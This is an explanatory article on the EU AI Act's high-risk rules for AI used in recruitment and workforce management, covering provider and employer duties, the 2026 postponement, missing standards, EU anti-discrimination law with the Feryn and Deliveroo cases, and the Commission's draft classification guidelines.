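# The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI in hiring and workforce management

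## The AI Act's main terms, responsible parties and dates

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The Act classes many of the systems that employers use to recruit, select, manage or dismiss people as high-risk. Companies may sell or use high-risk systems only if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. These requirements do not yet apply to employment systems. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment often called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

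### The parties in a typical case

Suppose a logistics firm in Belgium advertises a job and receives 1,000 applications. It uses a tool bought from a software company to compare each CV with the job description, then score and rank the applicants. A recruiter reads the top fifty applications. The software company pays an AI laboratory for access to the language model used in the tool, rather than training its own.

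The AI Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions (*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up text of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). "Infers" is the most important word, because a recital of the Act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience would therefore not be an AI system, but a model that has learned to judge how well a CV fits a job is one.

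The software company is the provider because it developed the system, or had someone develop it, and markets it under its own name. The logistics firm is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. If a recruitment agency ran the tool on the firm's behalf, the agency would be a deployer. If the firm's own engineers built the tool for internal use, the firm would be both provider and deployer, because putting a system it developed into service for its own use makes it a provider, just as selling the system would. The Act covers a provider in California that sells into the EU, as well as providers and deployers outside the EU when someone uses the system's output in the EU.

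Most of what follows depends on the system's intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it. Under the definition, the instructions for use, technical documentation, and sales material and statements all help establish that purpose. A vendor whose website advertises candidate ranking would therefore struggle to use a line in the contract to argue that the product is only a document reader.

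The underlying language model is a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' systems. Its maker is also a provider, but of the model, and has separate duties under another chapter. The high-risk class applies to systems, so a model is not high-risk merely because it can rank applicants.

### Four levels of regulation

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk that their use creates. It bans the riskiest practices, such as inferring employees' emotions from biometric data, with narrow exceptions. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, such as a lift or medical device, or a safety component of one, or if it serves a use listed in Annex III. Point 4 of that annex covers employment, including the selection of candidates, so the ranking tool falls into this class. A third group of systems carries only transparency duties. For example,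 a chatbot that answers questions about a vacancy must make clear that it is a machine. All other systems, such as a spelling checker for job advertisements, are largely unregulated.

Some duties apply across risk levels. Transparency duties also apply to high-risk systems that talk to applicants. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even for systems at the lowest risk level. The 2026 amendment softened this duty by adding that nobody has to guarantee a particular level of literacy.

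For a high-risk system, Articles 9 to 15 hold the substance:

- Article 9 requires a risk management process that runs through the system's whole life, in which the provider identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduces them and tests the result.
- Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used in training, validation and testing, including an examination for likely biases.
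- Article 11 requires technical documentation, complete before the system goes on the market and up to date afterwards.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, so that others can later trace how it behaved.
- Article 13 requires instructions that let the deployer interpret the output and know the system's limits.
- Article 14 requires a design that allows people to oversee the system, disregard its output or stop it.
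- Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The provider is responsible for these duties, which cover how to build the product. The employer has separate duties, mainly in Article 26, on how to use it.

### How a provider shows compliance

Providers of employment systems assess their own systems under a procedure called internal control, and no outside body inspects a hiring tool before it goes on sale. The 2026 amendment did not change this. The European Parliament and Council drew up a list of system types for outside assessors, and the only Annex III systems on it were biometric ones.

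The provider first sets up a quality management system, the written procedures that Article 17 requires for design, testing, data handling and the correction of faults. It then compiles the technical documentation, which for the ranking tool would describe the intended purpose, the model and its data, the design choices, the test results, the human oversight measures and the plan for monitoring the product after sale. Finally, the provider carries out the conformity assessment. It checks the quality management system against Article 17 and the documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that the development process and monitoring plan match the documentation.

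If the system passes the assessment, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, a formal statement that the system meets the requirements, and keeps it for ten years. The provider also affixes the CE marking, which toys and electrical goods carry too, and registers itself and the system in an EU database. Public authorities that use such a system must register their use, but private employers need not. The system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.

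The amendment lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and firms just above that size, submit technical documentation on a simplified form that the Commission is to design. Under the amendment, a quality management system should also be proportionate to the provider's size, without lowering the level of protection.

Self-assessment is cheap and quick, but it relies heavily on the provider, which has the most to gain from a favourable result. National market surveillance authorities provide an outside check later, or the European Commission's AI Office does if one company makes both the model and the system built on it. Providers must also report serious incidents. These include deaths, damage and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by a ranking tool could count.

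### Harmonised standards and the delay

A provider assessing its own ranking tool must achieve "appropriate" accuracy under Article 15 and examine for possible bias under Article 10, but the articles specify neither an accuracy figure nor a bias test. Harmonised standards are meant to supply this detail. At the European Commission's request, two private bodies, the European Committee for Standardisation and its electrotechnical counterpart (together CEN-CENELEC), write technical documents that turn the legal requirements into engineering practice. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. After that, if a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers, which is known as a presumption of conformity.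 Following a standard is voluntary, but a provider that proves compliance by other means must work out and defend its own interpretation of "appropriate".

The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing by its research service, reports that the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, then extended it to August 2025, and that the standards bodies missed both dates. In October 2025 they adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional and temporary. A draft that did well in the enquiry, the stage at which national members comment, could skip the final formal vote, and the comments would be left for the next edition.

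The Commission proposed its package of simpler digital rules on 19 November 2025, as the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported. The original start date was then less than a year away. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The amendment is dated 8 July, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties it postponed would have begun. In the recitals, the legislature attributes the postponement to missing standards and guidance and to member states' slowness in setting up the Act's supervisory authorities. It reasoned that both would have raised the cost of compliance too far to justify keeping the date.

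One standard, EN 18286, has since been published. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires of providers, and does not specify how accurate a CV ranking has to be. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), which announced the publication at the end of July, overstates the standard's effect when it says "This standard changes everything". Publication also did not bring the presumption of conformity, which requires citation in the Official Journal. The tracker Digital Policy Alert dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October.

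In late October 2026, there was still no standard to cite for Articles 9 to 15. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft for Article 9, went out for enquiry in May. The cybersecurity draft reached the same stage on 7 May, more than eight months after its due date, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* forecasts publication in January 2027. For logging, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the enquiry began over fifteen months late and forecasts publication on 30 May 2027. If that forecast holds and citation takes three months, as it did for EN 18286, vendors would have a usable logging standard for about three months before December 2027. Further delay would use up that time. The new start date does not depend on standards being ready, and the amendment says only that the Commission should make sure support is in place in time. The Commission can also write common specifications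 in place of standards.

Who writes the standards is also disputed, because choices about acceptable error or bias are not purely technical. Work in progress on the standards is confidential. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed a non-governmental organisation's complaint that the Commission had done too little to make the process transparent and inclusive. The Ombudsman found no maladministration and closed the case on 25 November 2026, but asked the Commission for more openness.

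### What applies when

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported, but only for the rules that applied by then. These no longer included the main duties for hiring tools. The table follows Articles 111 and 113 as amended.

| Date | What starts to apply | Meaning for hiring and workforce tools |
|---|---|---|
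| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy, banned practices | Already binding on vendors and employers |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance; most rules on penalties | Already binding on the maker of the underlying language model |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act's general start date, including most transparency duties | Already binding, for example on chatbots that talk to applicants |
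| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before 2 August 2026; new bans on sexual imagery | Already binding, with little bearing on ranking |
| 2 December 2027 | Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, for Annex III systems | High-risk classification, Articles 9 to 15, and the main duties of providers and employers |
| 2 August 2028 | The same sections for AI in regulated products | Not relevant to ordinary hiring software |
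| 2 August 2030 | Final date for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | A city's existing recruitment tool must comply by then |
| No fixed date | Older systems for private employers | Exempt until their design changes significantly |

The amendment postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III. The articles on conformity assessment and registration are in a later section and have formally applied since August 2026, but they cover no systems until the classification rules in Section 1 take effect.

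Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* on the law site Verfassungsblog, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and said that the EU had only given itself more time. She argues that the Act overregulates and that the amendment failed to fix this. She is largely right that the content of the hiring rules changed little. The list of employment uses is the same, and so are most of the requirements, apart from adjustments such as a wider permission to process sensitive data when testing for bias.

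But the extra time has a lasting effect. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system lawfully placed on the market or put into service before the start date is exempt from the rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Parliament and Council explain in a recital that once a vendor has sold one copy before that date, it may keep selling copies of the same type and model with no additional obligations. Moving the start date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 therefore exempted another sixteen months of new products, and for private employers the exemption has no end date.

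How much this helps a vendor depends on what counts as a significant change. The original Act's recitals equate the term with substantial modification, but that definition refers to changes not foreseen in the first conformity assessment, which older tools never had. Vendors often replace the language model inside a ranking tool, and this looks like a design change on any ordinary reading. A minor update to the wording of the model's instructions probably is not. The question matters less for tools intended for public authorities, because providers and deployers must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030.

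## The rights at stake in hiring and at work

A ranking tool that is exempt from the AI Act because its vendor sold it before the Act's rules applied is still subject to older EU laws on discrimination and data protection. The Act covers hiring because of those laws and the fundamental rights behind them.

### Why the Act covers employment

In recital 57 of the AI Act, which sets out the legislature's reasons for the rules on employment, the European Parliament and Council of the EU say that systems used to recruit, promote, monitor or dismiss people can appreciably affect their career prospects, livelihoods and rights as workers. They add that these tools can perpetuate past discrimination against women or on grounds of age, disability, racial or ethnic origin, or sexual orientation. Tools that monitor performance and behaviour may also undermine privacy and data protection. The reasoning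 extends to people who work through platforms, such as food delivery riders. The 2026 amendment did not change the recital. *Recital 57*, a reference page by the compliance software vendor Holistic AI, records that the wording has not changed since adoption.

Hiring models can repeat past discrimination because they learn from past decisions. Suppose the logistics firm has hired mostly men as drivers for twenty years, and a vendor trains a model to predict which applicants the firm's recruiters would have picked. The model will tend to give higher scores to CVs that resemble those of past hires, though nobody intended to favour men. A vendor may also sell the same tool to hundreds of firms, so one fault can keep an applicant out of many more jobs than a prejudiced recruiter at a single firm could.

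According to recital 52, the legislature weighed both the severity and the probability of possible harm when it classed uses as high-risk. The case for severity in recital 57 is good, since most people depend on their wages, but the recital contains no figures on probability.

### The Charter rights

The rights at stake come from the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which became binding in 2009 and was published in its present form in 2016. Eight of its articles matter most in hiring and at work.

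| Charter article | What it guarantees | What it protects in hiring or at work |
|---|---|---|
| 1, human dignity | Respect for the worth of every person | Applicants, against degrading tests or treatment |
| 7, private life | Respect for private and family life, home and communications | Applicants, against a tool that searches their private accounts or guesses whether they plan to have children |
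| 8, data protection | Fair use of personal data for specified purposes, with a right to see and correct the data | An applicant who wants to correct an employment date that the tool misread |
| 21, non-discrimination | Freedom from discrimination on any ground, such as ethnic origin, disability or age | Applicants, against a lower score on such a ground |
| 23, equality of women and men | Equality in all areas, including employment, work and pay | Women, against a model that has learned to favour men; the article also permits some measures in favour of the under-represented sex |
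| 27, information and consultation | Timely information and consultation, where EU or national law provides for it | Mainly existing staff, for example when an employer brings in a tool to rank them for promotion |
| 31, fair working conditions | Conditions that respect health, safety and dignity, with limits on hours, rest periods and paid leave | People already hired, for example when software assigns their shifts |
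| 47, effective remedy | Access to a court that can put a violation right | A rejected applicant who wants to challenge the decision |

Article 28, which FRA's *Title IV Solidarity* reproduces, adds a right to collective action, including strikes. FRA is the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights.

An applicant cannot simply invoke these articles against a private company. The Charter binds national authorities, and only when they implement EU law, as the European Commission explains in its guide to Article 27. An applicant will usually rely on legislation that gives effect to the rights, such as the GDPR for personal data and three directives for equal treatment. Directives are EU laws that member states must write into their own law, and these three apply to private employers through that national law.

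### Direct and indirect discrimination

*Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) prohibits discrimination based on racial or ethnic origin, *Council Directive 2000/78/EC* (2000) covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) covers sex. All three apply to selection criteria, recruitment conditions, promotion, pay and dismissal in both the public and private sectors. None of them mentions AI, but they cover AI scores that decide who gets an interview, because such a score is a selection criterion whether a person or a model produced it.

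The directives cover fewer grounds than the Charter, which also names social origin, language, property and political opinion. A model that marks down applicants from poor families may therefore breach none of the directives, unless this also disadvantages a group they protect. The two Council directives also do not cover differences of treatment based on nationality, so checking that an applicant has permission to work is not in itself discrimination under them.

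Direct discrimination means treating someone worse on a protected ground than another person "is, has been or would be treated" in a comparable situation. O'Cinneide, in *Key Concepts in EU Discrimination Legislation*, calls the directives' definitions essentially identical. Because of the words "would be", an applicant need not find a real rival who was treated better. It would be direct discrimination if the ranking tool gave the same CV a lower score under a Moroccan name than under a Flemish one because of the ethnic origin the name suggested.

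Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage compared with others, unless the employer can justify it. Neither this definition nor that of direct discrimination mentions intention. The directives also treat an instruction to discriminate as discrimination. It is uncertain whether this covers a recruiter who types "prefer men" into a language model, because the provision seems to be meant for instructions given to people, but the resulting ranking would be direct discrimination anyway.

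### Justification and exceptions

Take a tool that lowers the scores of warehouse applicants whose CVs contain mistakes in Dutch. This is likely to put people of foreign origin at a particular disadvantage. To justify the criterion, the employer has to get through three steps:

1. The employer needs a legitimate aim. Making sure that warehouse staff understand safety instructions is one. Keeping the workforce similar to the present one is not.
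2. The criterion must be appropriate, meaning that it actually serves the aim. Spelling in a CV is weak evidence of whether someone understands a shouted warning, and many applicants have help with their CVs.
3. The criterion must be necessary, so the employer cannot rely on it if a less harmful method would do. A five-minute conversation would test understanding directly.

The criterion fails the second and third steps here, though it might pass all the steps for a job writing letters to customers. This is a difficulty for vendors, who sell one scoring method for many vacancies. Evidence that a score predicts performance in general helps to show that the score is appropriate, but whether it is necessary depends on the job. A model that only predicts whom past recruiters would have chosen is even harder to justify, because imitating earlier choices is not a legitimate aim in itself. Employers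 do not, however, have to lower the standard of the work. A recital to Directive 2000/78/EC confirms that they need not hire someone who is unable or unavailable to do the core work of the job.

Direct discrimination has no general defence of this kind, but member states may allow an exception for a genuine and determining occupational requirement. A characteristic linked to the protected ground must be essential because of the nature or context of the work, the objective must be legitimate, and the requirement must be proportionate. For example, a theatre could clearly require a woman for the role of Antigone. The recitals of both Council directives restrict the exception to "very limited circumstances", and probably no warehouse job would qualify. Religious organisations have a separate exception for requirements based on their ethos.

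Age and disability have special rules. Member states may permit openly different treatment by age if it passes a similar test of aim and means, for example a maximum recruitment age based on the training a post requires. Employers must also make reasonable accommodation for disabled people, which means taking appropriate measures so that they can get, do or advance in a job, unless the burden would be disproportionate. An applicant with a speech impairment might need an alternative to an interview that software scores, even if the software treats everyone's speech the same way.

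### The Feryn judgment

The European Court of Justice's *Centrum voor gelijkheid van kansen en voor racismebestrijding v Firma Feryn NV* (2008) shows how broad the concept of direct discrimination is. Feryn, a Belgian company, sold and installed doors. According to Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, its director said the company was looking for fitters but could not employ people of Moroccan origin because customers were reluctant to let them into their homes. The Belgian equality body sued, and a Brussels labour court referred the case to the Court of Justice.

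The Court ruled that the public statement was itself direct discrimination in recruitment, even without an identifiable victim, because it was likely to dissuade people from applying and so hindered their access to the labour market. Feryn could still defend itself by showing that its recruitment practice did not match the statement, as the New Law Journal reported.

This matters for automated hiring because a rejected applicant rarely knows how a tool scored anyone else. Where national law lets an equality body sue, it may be able to challenge an openly discriminatory filter before any applicant comes forward. Most employers will not announce such a filter and may not know they have one. If Feryn had ranked its fitters by customer ratings and trained a model on the results, the customers' reluctance could have lowered the scores of Moroccan applicants without any statement from the director.

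### Deliveroo's rider ranking

On 31 December 2020, the Court of Bologna ruled against the food delivery company Deliveroo over a hidden effect of this sort, in a case brought by three local trade unions. Fernández Sánchez (2021), in *Frank, Deliveroo's conscious algorithm*, describes the ruling as the first time a court in Europe had questioned how an algorithmic management system treated workers.

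*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) explains how Deliveroo ranked its riders. Riders booked shifts through an app, which opened at 11 a.m. for those with the highest scores and at 3 p.m. and 5 p.m. for the rest, who could choose only from the shifts that were left. The score combined "reliability", which fell when a rider failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked shift, and "participation", which counted availability at peak times, from 8 p.m. to 10 p.m. on Fridays to Sundays. Riders could cancel without penalty up to 24 hours ahead. After that, they lost points for an absence whatever the reason, even if they were on strike.

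The court found indirect discrimination because the rule, though neutral on its face, disadvantaged riders who acted on their convictions by striking. Deliveroo argued that strikers could protect their scores by logging in and then making no deliveries. The court rejected this because riders had to travel to their work zone to log in, which is hardly compatible with staying away from work. Deliveroo also produced no evidence of how the system operated. A witness said that the company could protect a rider's score after certain accidents or a system failure. That testimony badly weakens any claim that Deliveroo had to ignore riders' reasons for not working, since it could presumably have made an exception for strikes too.

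Deliveroo had to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the ruling on its website and an extract in a national newspaper. Lomas reports in *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm* that a Deliveroo spokesperson responded that the judgment concerned an old booking model the company no longer used. According to Purificato, that model ended on 2 November 2020, about two months before the ruling.

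The decision is a limited precedent because it came from a court of first instance and depended on reading "belief" to include trade union activity, an interpretation some Italian scholars reject. Purificato defends it, partly because the European Court of Human Rights treats the protection of personal opinions as one purpose of freedom of association. However, the court's analysis of reasons for absence does not depend on this reading and would also apply to illness that amounts to a disability.

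Deliveroo's score also seems to have come from simple counts. If people wrote all the rules, the software may not have been an AI system under the Act, but discrimination law still applied to it.

### Proxies for protected traits

Vendors often remove ethnicity, sex and age from the data a model receives. This prevents the model from using those fields, but other information, called a proxy, may stand in for them.

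Suppose the logistics firm's tool gives lower scores to applicants from certain postcodes. If ethnic groups live in different districts, this may put one of them at a particular disadvantage, and the firm must then justify the criterion. It might say that it needs people who can start at 5 a.m. That aim is legitimate, but a postcode is a crude measure of whether someone can arrive on time, and the firm could simply ask applicants. If the model had learned the pattern from past rejections, the firm might have no aim to offer. If someone had chosen the postcodes to keep an ethnic group out, that would be direct discrimination, because ethnic origin would be the reason for the lower scores.

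The legal significance of a career gap depends on its cause, which a model may not know. Under Directive 2006/54/EC, any less favourable treatment of a woman related to pregnancy or maternity leave is discrimination, and the provision contains no justification test. An employer would therefore find it hard to defend a tool that marks a woman down for the months she spent on maternity leave. The employer might answer that the model had only dates and treated every gap alike. Even if a court accepted that, penalising gaps would probably disadvantage women as a group, and the employer would have to show why unbroken employment was necessary for the job. A gap caused by a disability would raise similar questions, but time spent travelling usually would not.

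The directives set no percentage at which a disadvantage becomes a "particular" one. Their definitions leave open how large a difference in scores has to be, and statistical measures of bias do not answer that question.

### What the AI Act adds

A discrimination claim normally begins after an employer has turned someone down, but the duties for high-risk AI start earlier. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, explain that a high-risk system must meet the requirements when the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, whether or not anyone is using it yet. Under the risk management process in Article 9, a vendor of the postcode model would have to consider whether addresses stand in for ethnic origin, look for that effect in its data and tests, and deal with what it found before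 the first sale.

The Act also places duties on the vendor, which is best able to discover the problem because it chose the training data and can test the model on thousands of CVs. The employer is the natural defendant in a discrimination case, since it usually sets the selection criteria and makes the decision, but it may know little about how a purchased model works. It makes sense for the employer to have duties too, because only the employer knows what a particular vacancy requires and whether a gap in employment matters for it.

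Meding (2025), in *It's complicated. The relationship of algorithmic fairness and non-discrimination regulations*, points out that the rules for high-risk systems draw on both traditional discrimination law and machine learning's concepts of fairness. The rules do not make the two equivalent. Even if a provider's tool treats everyone fairly, the provider can break the Act by failing to keep proper documentation. An employer can also discriminate unlawfully with a tool that passed its conformity assessment, because the CE marking is no defence under the directives.

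The Act also leaves room for stronger protection. In Osborne Clarke's text of the amended Act, Article 2 leaves the GDPR in force, apart from specific provisions such as the new permission to process sensitive data. It also allows member states to keep or introduce laws that better protect workers when employers use AI, and to encourage collective agreements that do the same.

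## Recruitment and management uses classed as high-risk

The AI Act's high-risk duties for employment apply only to AI systems intended for a use listed in Annex III, point 4, whereas discrimination law applies to every way of choosing or managing staff. The European Commission can change the list only through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and only under conditions that the Act sets.

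### The wording of point 4

Point 4 is titled "Employment, workers' management and access to self-employment". Its first half, point 4(a), covers AI systems intended to be used "for the recruitment or selection of natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. This includes "in particular" systems that "place targeted job advertisements", "analyse and filter job applications" or "evaluate candidates".

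Point 4(b) covers AI systems whose intended use is to:

- "make decisions affecting terms of work-related relationships", such as pay or working hours
- decide on "the promotion or termination of work-related contractual relationships"
- "allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics"
- "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour of persons in such relationships".

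The Act defines hardly any of these terms. Article 6(5) therefore required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May. William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) notes that the EU moved the deadlines for the rules themselves in the same week. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a compliance vendor's guide, the consultation closed on 23 July after an extension, and the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

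There was no sign of a final version by late November. *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (European Commission, 2026), which summarises a meeting of member states' representatives on 18 November, does not mention one. Neither does *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published six days later.

Even the final version of the guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, a briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, still calls them a strong indication of the Commission's likely approach and says national market surveillance authorities are likely to follow them. The guidelines cover only whether a system is high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells says separate guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers will come later.

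### Why a human decision-maker makes no difference

In the draft, the European Commission says that a recruiter making the final choice is no reason to leave a ranking tool off the list, though vendors often describe such tools as decision support on that basis. Classification depends on the tool's intended purpose, which doesn't change when a recruiter checks the results. The Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so letting a provider escape the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer would make little sense. Human involvement can matter only when a provider claims one of the exemptions for minor tasks.

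The logistics firm's tool shows why this is sensible. The firm's recruiter reads the top fifty of 1,000 applications and chooses freely among them, but the tool has in effect rejected the other 950. The Commission gives a similar example from ride-hailing, where people can formally review drivers' earnings but appeals rarely change the outcome.

The Commission treats a tool as evaluating candidates if it "appreciably influences" the decision, and treats a manager's decision as covered by point 4(b) if the manager "significantly relies" on the system's output. A vendor therefore cannot avoid the high-risk classification just because a recruiter is involved. It might argue that the recruiter makes little use of the output, but that would be hard to argue if its own website promises faster shortlisting.

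A vendor cannot avoid the high-risk list by dividing the work among several programs. For example, one module might extract each applicant's work history, another compare it with the vacancy and a third sort the results. The Commission would assess them as a single system if their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. It takes the same approach to AI agents that coordinate linked actions.

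### Recruitment, selection and advertising

According to the European Commission, recruitment starts when an employer identifies or tries to attract possible applicants, and it continues until the parties sign a contract. Searching a database for people who have never applied therefore counts as recruitment. The Commission cites the Feryn judgment in support.

Recruitment ends when the employer has hired the person and can remove them only through a dismissal procedure. An automated check on a provisional hire still falls under point 4(a) if the person could lose the job because of it. A chatbot that explains company policies to a new employee does not fall under point 4(a), but it may fall under point 4(b) if it also feeds information into performance reviews.

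In the draft, "selection" means the stage of recruitment at which an employer assesses and shortlists candidates. It also means choosing a self-employed person for a contract, which people would not normally call recruitment.

Targeted job advertisements are on the high-risk list because they affect who learns of a vacancy. The Commission's example is a system that collects data on how social media users browse, then picks an audience for a vacancy by criteria such as age and educational background. Such a system is always high-risk if it relies on profiling. Otherwise, it is high-risk if it meaningfully affects access to jobs or could lead to discrimination.

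Some choices of audience do not count as targeting. The logistics firm could use AI to place a driver vacancy on websites about lorries, because the placement depends on the page's content and any visitor can see the advertisement. It could probably also restrict the audience to people with the right driving licence, because the job objectively requires one. A preference for recent graduates would not meet that standard if other people could do the work.

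The advertisement must also concern a specific vacancy. General publicity about a firm's culture and benefits falls outside point 4(a), even if software uses demographic data to find a suitable audience, as long as the publicity is not discriminatory. This line is convenient but weak, because if a firm shows its publicity mostly to young men for a year, young men may be more likely to look for its vacancies later.

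### Filtering and evaluating candidates

The European Commission treats analysing and filtering applications as a continuum, so a system can fall under point 4(a) without doing both. Analysis that influences who reaches the next stage counts as filtering. Software that only converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories may be exempt because the task is preparatory. If it also produces a suitability score or a competence profile that affects shortlisting, it falls under point 4(a).

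Evaluation means any assessment of a candidate's suitability, merit or potential, whether the output is a number, a prediction or a comment. The table lists some of the Commission's examples.

| System | Within point 4(a)? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tool that compares CVs with a vacancy and names the "top 5 candidates" | Yes | Recruiters can override the ranking, but it is a primary input for their decisions |
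| Search of social media, job boards and CV databases for possible candidates | Yes | The search produces the shortlist |
| Scoring of written or spoken answers in an online assessment | Yes | The scores determine who gets an interview |
| Background check that gives each applicant a risk score | Yes | Recruiters may exclude "high risk" applicants before reading their files |
| Camera test of the eyesight and reaction speed of would-be pilots | Yes | The results determine who is eligible |
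| Publicity for the employer without a specific vacancy | No | Nobody can apply for a job through it |
| Tracking of anonymised online comments about the employer | No | The tool does not recruit or select anyone |
| Check for discriminatory wording in job advertisements | No | The tool examines the advertisement, not the applicants |
| Tool that a candidate uses alone to improve a CV or find vacancies | No | The candidate controls it, and only the candidate sees the results |

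Of the examples, the background check gives an applicant the least chance of noticing a mistake. The system combines official records, social network history and, where the law permits, financial data. It may flag an unexplained employment gap, a debt or "controversial online activity". An applicant who spent a year caring for a parent could receive a higher risk score without a recruiter asking about the gap. Because the system profiles applicants, none of the exemptions applies.

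In the last row of the table, the classification depends on who controls the tool. An app that a jobseeker uses to rank vacancies is outside point 4(a), but a system that an employment agency's caseworkers use to suggest vacancies to the same jobseeker is inside it. Both could produce the same results, and the same harm if they steered women towards lower-paid work. The Commission draws this distinction because the candidate starts and manages the use of the app, outside the employer's control. This reasoning is persuasive for a CV editor, but less so for a job board that employers pay to promote their vacancies, where the candidate may start the search but does not control what appears first.

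Whether software for writing job descriptions is high-risk depends partly on who determines the qualifications. Suppose a recruiter at the logistics firm lists a warehouse job's tasks and necessary qualifications, such as a forklift permit, and software turns the list into readable text. The Commission considers this a narrow procedural task that is exempt from the high-risk class. If the recruiter enters only "warehouse worker, early shift" and the software works out the qualifications itself, the system is high-risk. It might require five years of unbroken experience because earlier advertisements did, and so deter or exclude people who could do the job. The first tool also becomes high-risk if the vendor adds a function that compares CVs with the finished description and recommends candidates.

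This boundary is right in principle, since a requirement in an advertisement can exclude more people than a low score does, but it is easy to cross by accident. A language model given a short request will often fill in missing requirements, and the recruiter may not notice which ones came from the model. Classification depends on the purpose for which the provider offers the product, so a vendor that wants its tool to be exempt would have to design and describe it accordingly. A general assistant sold for any purpose raises separate questions about who is responsible.

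### Freelancers and platform workers

No part of point 4 requires an employment contract. Its title includes access to self-employment, and recital 57 mentions platform work. The Court of Justice has long defined a worker as someone who performs services for pay under another person's direction for a certain time. The European Commission starts from this definition but also includes freelancers, independent professionals and platform workers wherever an AI system affects their access to work.

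Point 4 applies whether or not a courier is legally an employee, a question that platforms and riders have often taken to court. The practical reason is that a self-employed courier may depend on one app as much as an employee depends on one employer. If the Act covered only employees, a platform could also avoid it by changing its contracts.

The Commission interprets "selection" broadly. One of its examples is a website that ranks self-employed people for consumers who need help with various tasks. The Commission's general reason for covering recruitment is that employers know far more than candidates and have more power. That reason fits the website, because its ranking determines who gets seen and the people on it may depend on those assignments for their income. It does not fit the consumers well, since a household that needs someone to assemble a wardrobe is not an employer in any ordinary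 sense. The Court of Justice could still find that "selection" does not cover such websites.

These high-risk uses do not include evaluating companies or offers. If the logistics firm uses AI to compare tenders for a new warehouse roof, the system is not high-risk merely because one bid comes from a self-employed roofer. This holds only if the system assesses the offer rather than the roofer. A tool that marked down the bid because of the roofer's employment history would in effect select or reject a person.

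### Terms of work, promotion and termination

Point 4(b) applies once recruitment ends. The European Commission interprets "decision" to mean any act or omission attributable to the employer that materially affects a worker's contract or working conditions. The terms of a work relationship are those so basic that one side might not have agreed without them, such as pay, working time, leave and rest periods. A system that refuses requests for leave is therefore covered.

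Many uses of AI in everyday management are not classed as high-risk. Examples include software that assigns desks, or that sets the time of the lunch break within a shift without changing the total break. A tool that suggests flights for business trips is not high-risk either if employees can choose others within company policy. A system that tracks quiz results in a voluntary course and gives feedback only to the employee is also not high-risk, but it becomes so if the results count towards promotion or keeping the job.

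Promotion includes changes in grade, responsibility or pay, and a failure to promote can also count as a decision. Termination covers dismissal, redundancy and an AI-driven decision not to renew a fixed-term contract. A program that reminds a manager that a contract is about to expire, without suggesting what to do, may be exempt.

The Commission's example of an online tutoring platform shows how termination can occur without anyone dismissing a worker. The platform's tutors are self-employed. Its system combines student ratings, the share of lessons completed and punctuality logs from the video software into a performance score. If a tutor's score stays below 4 out of 5 for three consecutive weeks, the system suspends the account for a month. If the low ratings persist for another review period, it closes the account permanently. A tutor who scored 3.9 for three consecutive weeks would be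 suspended, but one who scored 3.5, 4.0 and 3.5 would not.

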